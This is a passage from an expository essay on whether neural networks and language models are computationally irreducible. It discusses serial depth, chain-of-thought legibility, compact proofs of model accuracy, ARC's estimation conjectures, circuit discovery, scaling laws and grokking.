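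These depths are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might compute the same function and nobody knows a practical way to find the shallowest one. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues also limit the circuit's size, because otherwise a giant lookup table could replace any network.) So it may be impossible to shorten a pass by much. But even a perfect shortcut would save only a fraction of a second of computer time. Anyone with the right hardware can already run the network and get its output without learning why it gave that output.

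### Generating text

A language model writes a paragraph one token at a time, running a new forward pass after each token. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering, and this text, called the chain of thought, may be many thousands of tokens long. Writing 10,000 tokens with the largest Gemma 3 model could take up to about 117 million sequential steps.

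This removes the limit on sequential depth. Theorems from 2024, summarised in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, show that transformers can carry out any polynomial-time computation if they write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens. They can therefore solve problems that a single pass can't, assuming such problems exist. For example, a suitable transformer could write out Rule 110 row by row, so predicting what transformers will write is as hard in general as predicting Rule 110. As with Rule 110, this doesn't rule out modest shortcuts, or easy predictions for particular models and prompts.

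Some experimental evidence also suggests that sequential work helps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* cites a 2025 experiment in which one long chain of reasoning did better on mathematics problems than a vote among several short ones, using the same total number of tokens. This fits the idea that the problems need sequential steps, but a longer chain also gives a model more chances to correct its mistakes.

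Its theoretical argument about school mathematics is weaker. A word problem is a network of small calculations, some of which depend on others, and evaluating an arbitrary network of this kind is P-complete. But the problems in the benchmark it discusses take two to eight steps, and large models have dozens of layers, so the theory doesn't rule out a model doing all eight steps in one pass.

If a task needs more sequential steps than one pass contains, a standard transformer has to write intermediate results into its text, where people can read them. Irreducibility would then make the model's work more visible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this idea to define opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable result and the next.

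The measure depends on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies it to a model that drafts a block of text and revises it over many rounds. If the drafts are readable, the bound on the model's opaque serial depth is 23,571, about 1.1 times that of the corresponding standard Gemma 4 model. If they aren't, the bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

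A long computation may also be unnecessary. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* proves that well-trained diffusion models with fixed-size outputs can't solve problems outside TC⁰, even with additional rounds of revision. The rounds happen one after another, but a much shallower computation could in principle solve the same problems.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for what counts as readable. A model's intermediate output counts if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other material that people understand, and if its developers haven't added new symbols without a meaning people understand or changed the model to treat the output as another kind of data. On this measure, opaque serial depth has grown slowly and mostly follows the number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues also quote OpenAI's chief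 scientist, who said that the depth of its current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

This could change. Some experimental designs feed a network's internal numbers back into it without turning them into words, which could allow very long computations that nobody can read. Further training could also make the written text illegible. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately ignore the effects of training on legibility so that developers can work out a model's depth before training it. A low depth figure therefore doesn't guarantee that the text can be understood.

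The lack of a shortcut could explain why nobody knows in advance what a model will conclude after an hour of reasoning, but not why people remain puzzled afterwards, when they have the whole text and can rerun any forward pass. They may doubt that the text reflects how the model reached its answer, but they would have the same doubt about a two-line answer.

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different texts. Someone who records the random choices can still repeat a run exactly if the computer does the arithmetic the same way each time. An agent that uses websites and talks to people is harder to repeat, because nobody has a copy of the world to run it in. Such agents are probably the strongest support for the forum post's claim. But the missing information is about the agent's surroundings, and an agent with a very simple program would be just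 as hard to predict in them.

### Training

Training usually starts from random weights. The computer measures the network's errors on a batch of examples, changes every weight slightly to reduce those errors, and moves on to the next batch. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, and training a large model can take more than a hundred thousand updates. Training therefore looks more like running an automaton than a forward pass does.

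Training can be universal in a limited sense. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that the standard training method, applied to a suitable network, can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm. So if P and NC are different, no method can drastically shorten every training run. But they had to design the network and its starting weights for the purpose, just as Cook had to design the starting row for Rule 110. Nobody has proved anything similar about the networks that companies train.

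*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* makes a related argument about reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. To estimate the reward from a plan, one usually has to follow it step by step. The paper proves that in some specially constructed decision problems, even choosing nearly optimal actions requires sequential computation. For realistic problems, it argues only that the steps probably cannot be skipped.

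Approximate predictions of training can be very good. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text after training, using runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. This coarse-grained shortcut gives the model's average error, but not its individual weights or which facts it will get wrong.

Philosophers have distinguished two complaints about trained networks. One is that experts can't say why a network gives a particular output for a particular input, and the other is that they can't say how the training data led to the weights. An irreducible training process would help to explain only the second. A model with just two weights can also have the second problem if it learned from millions of examples in random order and nobody recorded the order.

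But the history of the weights can't be what makes the finished network hard to understand. If someone picked random weights for an untrained network and happened to get exactly those of a trained one, the two networks would be equally hard to understand, although one had never been trained.

### Every possible input

Many of the questions people most want to answer concern all inputs at once, such as whether any prompt will make a model help with a crime. Worden (2026) argues in *AI and World Models* that nobody will ever be able to answer such questions for large networks. In Worden's view, a theory of the network would be a list of billions of weights, and the only way to use it would be to run the network on one input at a time.

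Worden compares this to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that those 120 entries are correct. This is a good example of something we can't trust, but it doesn't illustrate irreducibility, because each lookup takes one step and there is hardly any computation to shorten.

Questions about every input can be extremely hard even when each run is easy. A common component of networks, called a ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If x, y and z are each 0 or 1, then

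1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 when none is. To require that z be 0, one can replace z with 1 − z. Another ReLU can check that a whole list of such conditions holds. So a network with very few layers can test whether 100 yes-or-no choices satisfy a long list of conditions.

Testing one set of choices takes a single pass, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets, or about 10³⁰. Finding out whether any set satisfies all the conditions is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method works for every list of conditions.

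This difficulty is almost the opposite of irreducibility, because the 10³⁰ tests don't depend on one another. With enough processors, one could run them all at once and combine the results in about 100 further rounds. In an irreducible process, each step depends on the result of the one before, so more processors don't help.

Researchers can sometimes prove that a network has a property for every input. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, but in the same paper they proved several properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, designed to prevent collisions between drones. So Worden's claim that there is no deductive way to prove any general property is wrong for small networks. It is also wrong for large ones if trivial properties count, since a language model's last step guarantees that its probabilities add up to 1 for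 every input.

Worden supports the claim by arguing that an arbitrarily small change to the input might completely change the output. Rao notes that many networks satisfy a condition that rules this out by limiting how fast the output can change as the input changes. But the limit may be too loose to be useful, and changing one word in a prompt isn't an arbitrarily small change. Nobody has proved that a large language model will never give dangerous advice, and it would be hard even to state that property precisely enough to prove it.

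The size of the search explains why developers can't promise that a model is safe with every prompt, but not why they can't say how the model produced an answer they already have.

### Size and depth

To find out what makes networks hard to understand, philosophers have taken small decision trees, which are easy to understand, and given them properties of networks one at a time. A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no questions. A small tree remains clear if its questions involve continuous quantities such as height, or if it uses a variable that combines two others, as mass combines volume and density. It is already non-linear, because its output can jump from one answer to another. But no one can understand a tree with a million questions, which suggests that size is enough to make a model opaque.

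Sequential depth can pass the same test. Rule 30 has only eight entries, so anyone can understand one step. But nobody can say why a particular cell in the middle column is black after a million steps without going through the run. So a small system can be opaque too, and irreducibility, if Rule 30 has it, would be a good explanation of that opacity.

A forward pass is as large as the large tree but far shallower than that run. When people say they can't understand why a network gave a particular output, they are usually talking about a computation that has few sequential steps but involves billions of numbers.

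Size alone doesn't always make a system hard to explain, however. A tree with a million questions is easy to explain if the questions all follow one pattern, just as All Life is easy to explain on a grid of any size. We can't tell from the number of weights in a network whether they follow such a pattern.

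## 2023 to 2026: attempts to find shortcuts through trained networks

At least one trained network follows a pattern that people can write down. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13 (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). The network has one layer, 512 neurons and, going by the dimensions in the paper, about 227,000 weights. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and the network ended up answering nearly all the others correctly.

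### Addition on a circle

The network treats each number as an angle. For some whole number k, one unit is worth k/113 of a full turn, so 113 units make k full turns and lead back to the start. This takes care of the remainder automatically. If w is the angle of one unit, the network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa). It adds two angles using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

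and a similar one for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

With k = 14, the angle for 55 is 92/113 of a turn and the angle for 71 is 90/113, ignoring full turns. These add up to 69/113, which is also the angle for 13. But the angle for 21 is 68/113, so 21 scores 0.998 when 13 scores 1. The network widens such small gaps by using five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding up the scores. If all five counted equally, 13 would score 5 and 21 about 1.4.

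Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing parts of the network with the formula. Scores computed from the formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's own scores. Replacing the network's scores with these reduced the loss, a measure of its errors, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output significantly worsened performance, while removing everything else slightly improved it. The fit is incomplete, since a formula with a single frequency accounts for at least 85% of the variation in only 433 of the 512 neurons.

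Anyone can predict the network's answer with one addition and at most one subtraction, instead of hundreds of thousands of multiplications. People could do this before they studied the network's insides, because they had trained it to add. Reverse engineering showed how the network gets its answers and what will happen if someone removes a part. Nobody has a comparable formula for the text a language model writes.

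In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) points out that the researchers could decode this network only because they recognised the trigonometry. Another network might follow an equally simple pattern that nobody has learned to recognise.

Later work corrected and extended the explanation. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers trained on this task use one of two algorithms, Clock and Pizza. Clock is the method above. Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, and the direction of that midpoint also gives a + b. But if the two positions are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre and has no direction, so the network has to rely on its other frequencies.

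It was also unclear how neurons that only add up their inputs and set negative results to zero could produce what the identity requires. In 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues proposed that each neuron in a Pizza network contributes one thin rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve, and that this area is the quantity the network needs.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis from modular addition to the operations of other mathematical groups, such as applying one rearrangement of a set of objects after another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights represent numbers on a helix and seem to add them by a version of Clock, which explains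 only one of the models' many abilities.

### Proofs shorter than a full check

Nanda and colleagues could check every possible sum, but most networks have far too many possible inputs to check, so a general claim about a network's accuracy needs other support. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues asked whether an explanation of how a network works could shorten a proof of its accuracy.

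In one experiment, 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and 8,320 weights, were trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check them all. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. They work by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each unit, so a number that is larger by ten gets more than 200,000 times as much.

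A proof in this method is a calculation on the weights, together with an argument that its result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues compared 102 such calculations, including these three:

| Calculation | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
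| Bound the parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second calculation works because attention takes a weighted average, so if the network gives the correct answer for certain simpler lists made from the same numbers, it must also give the correct answer for the full list. The third assumes the worst case for some parts of the network, so it doesn't even have to go through all the triples.

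The figures give a rough measure of how compressible the network's behaviour is. Reducing the work by a factor of four million lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points, but reducing it by a further factor of 16 lowers the accuracy by another 25. This measure is only a lower bound on compressibility, because someone may yet find a better proof.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The network's attention depends on a product of several matrices, each close to a simple pattern. The small remainders follow no known pattern, so a proof that doesn't multiply the matrices out has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. For example, a hundred errors of +1 or −1 could add up to 100, but if they are independent, the total will typically be around 10. In these networks, the worst-case bound was orders of magnitude larger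 than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors mostly cancel, but the proof was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many networks there is no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, this would be close to Bedau's incompressibility, because working through the details would be the only way to establish that the errors don't build up. It would matter less to someone who only wants an estimate, since running one of these networks on 10,000 random inputs measures its accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

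*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any explanation of a network's mechanism, because a better explanation gives a tighter guarantee with a shorter calculation. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), which Gross co-wrote, used the method on networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier explanations of these networks, including the one in *A Toy Model of Universality*, yielded no useful guarantee. A new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, but the calculation was only about three times faster than checking every input.

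### Estimating an average without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, wants to replace worst-case proofs with good estimates. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is sampling, which means running it on random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling is very inefficient for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the risk. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each chance with about a million runs and multiply the results.

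In its matching sampling principle, ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most about as long as the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average outputs at least as well as sampling can in the same time. The algorithm has to work out its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalising from sample runs. The explanation doesn't have to be readable by people. Like Bedau's definition, the conjecture has to rule out storing the answer in advance, which ARC does by requiring the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions.

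Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, found a shortcut for estimating the average output of networks with random weights. An MLP is a plain network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. To see how the method works, suppose that a neuron's input follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. If the neuron applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, its average output is exactly σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Sampling would need about 21,000 runs to estimate that average with a typical error of 1%.

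Wu and colleagues extend this calculation to whole networks. They start from the distribution of the inputs and work out the averages, variances and correlations of the neurons in each layer from those in the layer before. For more accuracy, they also track higher-order cumulants, which describe how three or four neurons vary together. The method never runs the network on any particular input, as the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains.

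Wu and colleagues tested their method on networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers and 327,680 weights, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. They proved that for any fixed depth their method beats sampling if the network is wide enough, although the proof covers only certain kinds of neuron. They counted arithmetic operations instead of measuring running time, and in their current program some minor operations take up most of the running time.

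The method did especially well on rare events. In one test, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, it estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695 with a typical error of less than 30%. Sampling at such low probabilities does worse than guessing zero.

This resembles coarse-graining an automaton, since both replace the details with a summary and work out how the summary changes from step to step. But Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse rules are exact and follow one starting row, while the cumulants give an approximate average over all inputs, so tracking them is more like calculating the pressure of a gas. Tracking cumulants also requires going through every layer in order, so it reduces the total work but not the number of sequential steps. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any method of this kind can match sampling as the number of layers grows without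 limit.

The average output of a network with random weights is comparatively easy to estimate, even though the weights have no structure, because independent errors mostly cancel. This cancellation doesn't help with a worst-case proof. Training makes estimation harder because it selects weights that work together. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate one with sixteen, and this worked slightly less well than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees don't cover partly trained networks.

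ARC has reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights. ARC researchers had earlier found methods that beat plain sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs from small trained language models. But according to the summary of a talk, *Low probability estimation*, they have since moved on to simpler, random networks. Wu and colleagues call the general conjecture "bold". It would imply, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without playing any games.

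### Must there be an explanation?

The Alignment Research Center's confidence that such explanations exist comes from mathematician Timothy Gowers's more general idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find out why. The center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this idea into a precise conjecture.

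The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits so that the input can always be recovered from the output. An input is a hit if it and its output both end in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. Random outputs would therefore give about 1,024 hits on average, and the chance of none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Still, some circuits have no hits. A circuit that flips every bit has none, for the obvious reason that it turns the final zeros into ones.

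According to the conjecture, a fast procedure exists for checking arguments that a circuit has no hits. For every circuit without hits, the procedure would accept some argument of manageable length (polynomial in the circuit's size), but for 99% of random circuits it would accept no argument. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most computer scientists doubt that NP = coNP, because it would mean that whenever a problem of the satisfiability type has no solution, a reasonably short proof can show this.

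The conjecture allows for some coincidences that have no reason behind them. ARC's Hilton explains that ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, so if each should occur 1% of the time, about ten will occur by chance. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, suggest testing the idea on neural networks instead of circuits. They show that wide random networks with certain kinds of neuron have nearly independent outputs, which makes it possible to define what would count as a coincidence.

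ARC regards a trained network's low loss as a coincidence of this kind, because a random network would almost never do as well. If true, the conjecture supports the view that every trained network has an explanation of manageable length. But it sets no limit on how long finding that explanation would take, and using the explanation might take as long as running the network.

### Explanations that are hard to find

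Some researchers look for a circuit inside a trained network, a subset of its neurons and connections that does a particular job. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard even for a single input, and that many approximate versions of circuit-finding problems are hard too.

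Less ambitious searches can be easy. Suppose one removes a network's neurons one at a time in a fixed order. The full network gives the right output and the empty one normally doesn't, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks the circuit. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point among 1,000 neurons in about ten tests. The circuit just before that point works and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, though it may be much larger than necessary.

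Despite these hardness results, an explanation in the form of a smallest sufficient circuit always exists, because the whole network is sufficient. A single run can also confirm that a proposed circuit works for a given input. The results concern methods that must succeed on every network, including networks designed to be difficult.

Recording an explanation as it forms may also be easier than recovering it later. For example, the person who sets a time-lock puzzle already knows the factors that everyone else would have to search for. ARC similarly hopes to build an explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

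In other cases, mathematicians have proved that much smaller equivalents don't exist. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024) shows that a reversible circuit built from L random gates on n bits almost certainly has no equivalent with fewer than about L/(n³ log n) gates. For 100 bits, ignoring constants, this rules out shrinking the circuit by more than a factor of several million, even if it has an astronomical number of gates. But the theorem concerns random circuits, and trained networks are very unlike random ones.

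A short explanation that is easy to find could also make no sense to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the search for explanations that people can understand depends on an unproved conjecture that the algorithms by which networks generalise are themselves understandable to people. ARC doesn't assume this, so it wants explanations that a computer can use.

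### Forecasting the result of training

Very wide networks have a formula for the outcome of training. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed in 2018 that, with a suitable choice of starting weights, each weight changes less and less during training as the network gets wider. In the limit of infinite width, the effect of training becomes simple. If training reduces the squared error on a single example, the error after t steps is

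e(t) = (1 − ηK)ᵗ e(0)

where η is the size of the steps and K is a number that stays fixed throughout. Finding the error after a million steps therefore takes only one calculation, like finding the position of a pendulum. With many examples, K becomes a table with an entry for every pair of them. A million examples need a trillion entries, but the number of training steps still makes almost no difference to the work.

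This shortcut through training is as good as the one for Rule 90, but in this limit the network doesn't develop new internal features, so the formula leaves out much of what makes trained networks useful. The circles in the network that learned modular addition, for example, are features that formed during training.

Forecasts for large language models rely on scaling laws instead. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models in 2022, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted the formula

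L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where L is the loss in predicting the next token, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Training such a model takes about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and the formula takes fewer than ten.

A scaling law is a generalisation from experience. Nobody has derived it from the rule for updating the weights, so Bedau wouldn't count it as a derivation, just as he wouldn't count the observation that patterns in 3-3 Life always collapse. The fit can also be wrong. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and put the first term, the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, at about 1.82 instead of 1.69.

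Specific abilities are harder to forecast than loss, and some seem to appear abruptly as models grow. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues attributed many of these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each token right 90% of the time, it will get a ten-token answer entirely right only 35% of the time. At 99% per token, that rises to 90%. But giving partial credit doesn't make every ability predictable. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published data in 2025 and found that performance on specific tasks followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases.

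Two overviews from July 2026 describe the problem as unsolved. Keller and Eisenmann write in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) that people fail to predict many abilities from a model's objective, training data and design. Park says no systematic theory predicts which forms of reasoning will emerge at a given scale.

Even in the modular-addition network, researchers understood the timing of learning only after training had finished. The network memorised its training examples within about 1,400 rounds of training, but didn't start to answer new sums well until after about 9,400. This delayed success is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues showed that the trigonometric mechanism had been growing steadily between those two points. But to measure its growth, they had to know which five frequencies the finished network would use. They also say they have no way to predict when the change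 will happen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues nonetheless made some successful predictions using a theory of grokking. They explained grokking as a competition between memorisation and a general method that achieves the same result with smaller weights. They predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if they continued training it on a small enough set of examples, and their experiments confirmed this.

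### Larger models

The largest model in the Gemma 3 family has about 80,000 times as many weights as the four-layer networks in Wu and colleagues' tests, and more than three million times as many as those in Gross and colleagues' proofs. Gross and colleagues' networks also had no MLP layers, which hold most of the weights in a typical language model. Wu and colleagues' method starts from an exact formula for the distribution of inputs, but nobody has one for the prompts people write.

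Researchers have found parts of the mechanism in larger models. In 2025, Anthropic traced how its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers, and reported that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Anthropic was explaining runs that had already taken place, so it didn't test whether anyone could have predicted the answers with less work than running the model.

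None of these studies tests whether there is a shortcut through a long chain of reasoning, in which a model reapplies the same weights for every token. Networks that reuse their weights at every step can carry out any computation, so ARC expects even the average output of random ones to be much harder to estimate than that of the networks it has studied so far. A cellular automaton also applies one rule repeatedly, and Wu and colleagues list the average behaviour of cellular automata among the problems on which their conjecture still needs testing.
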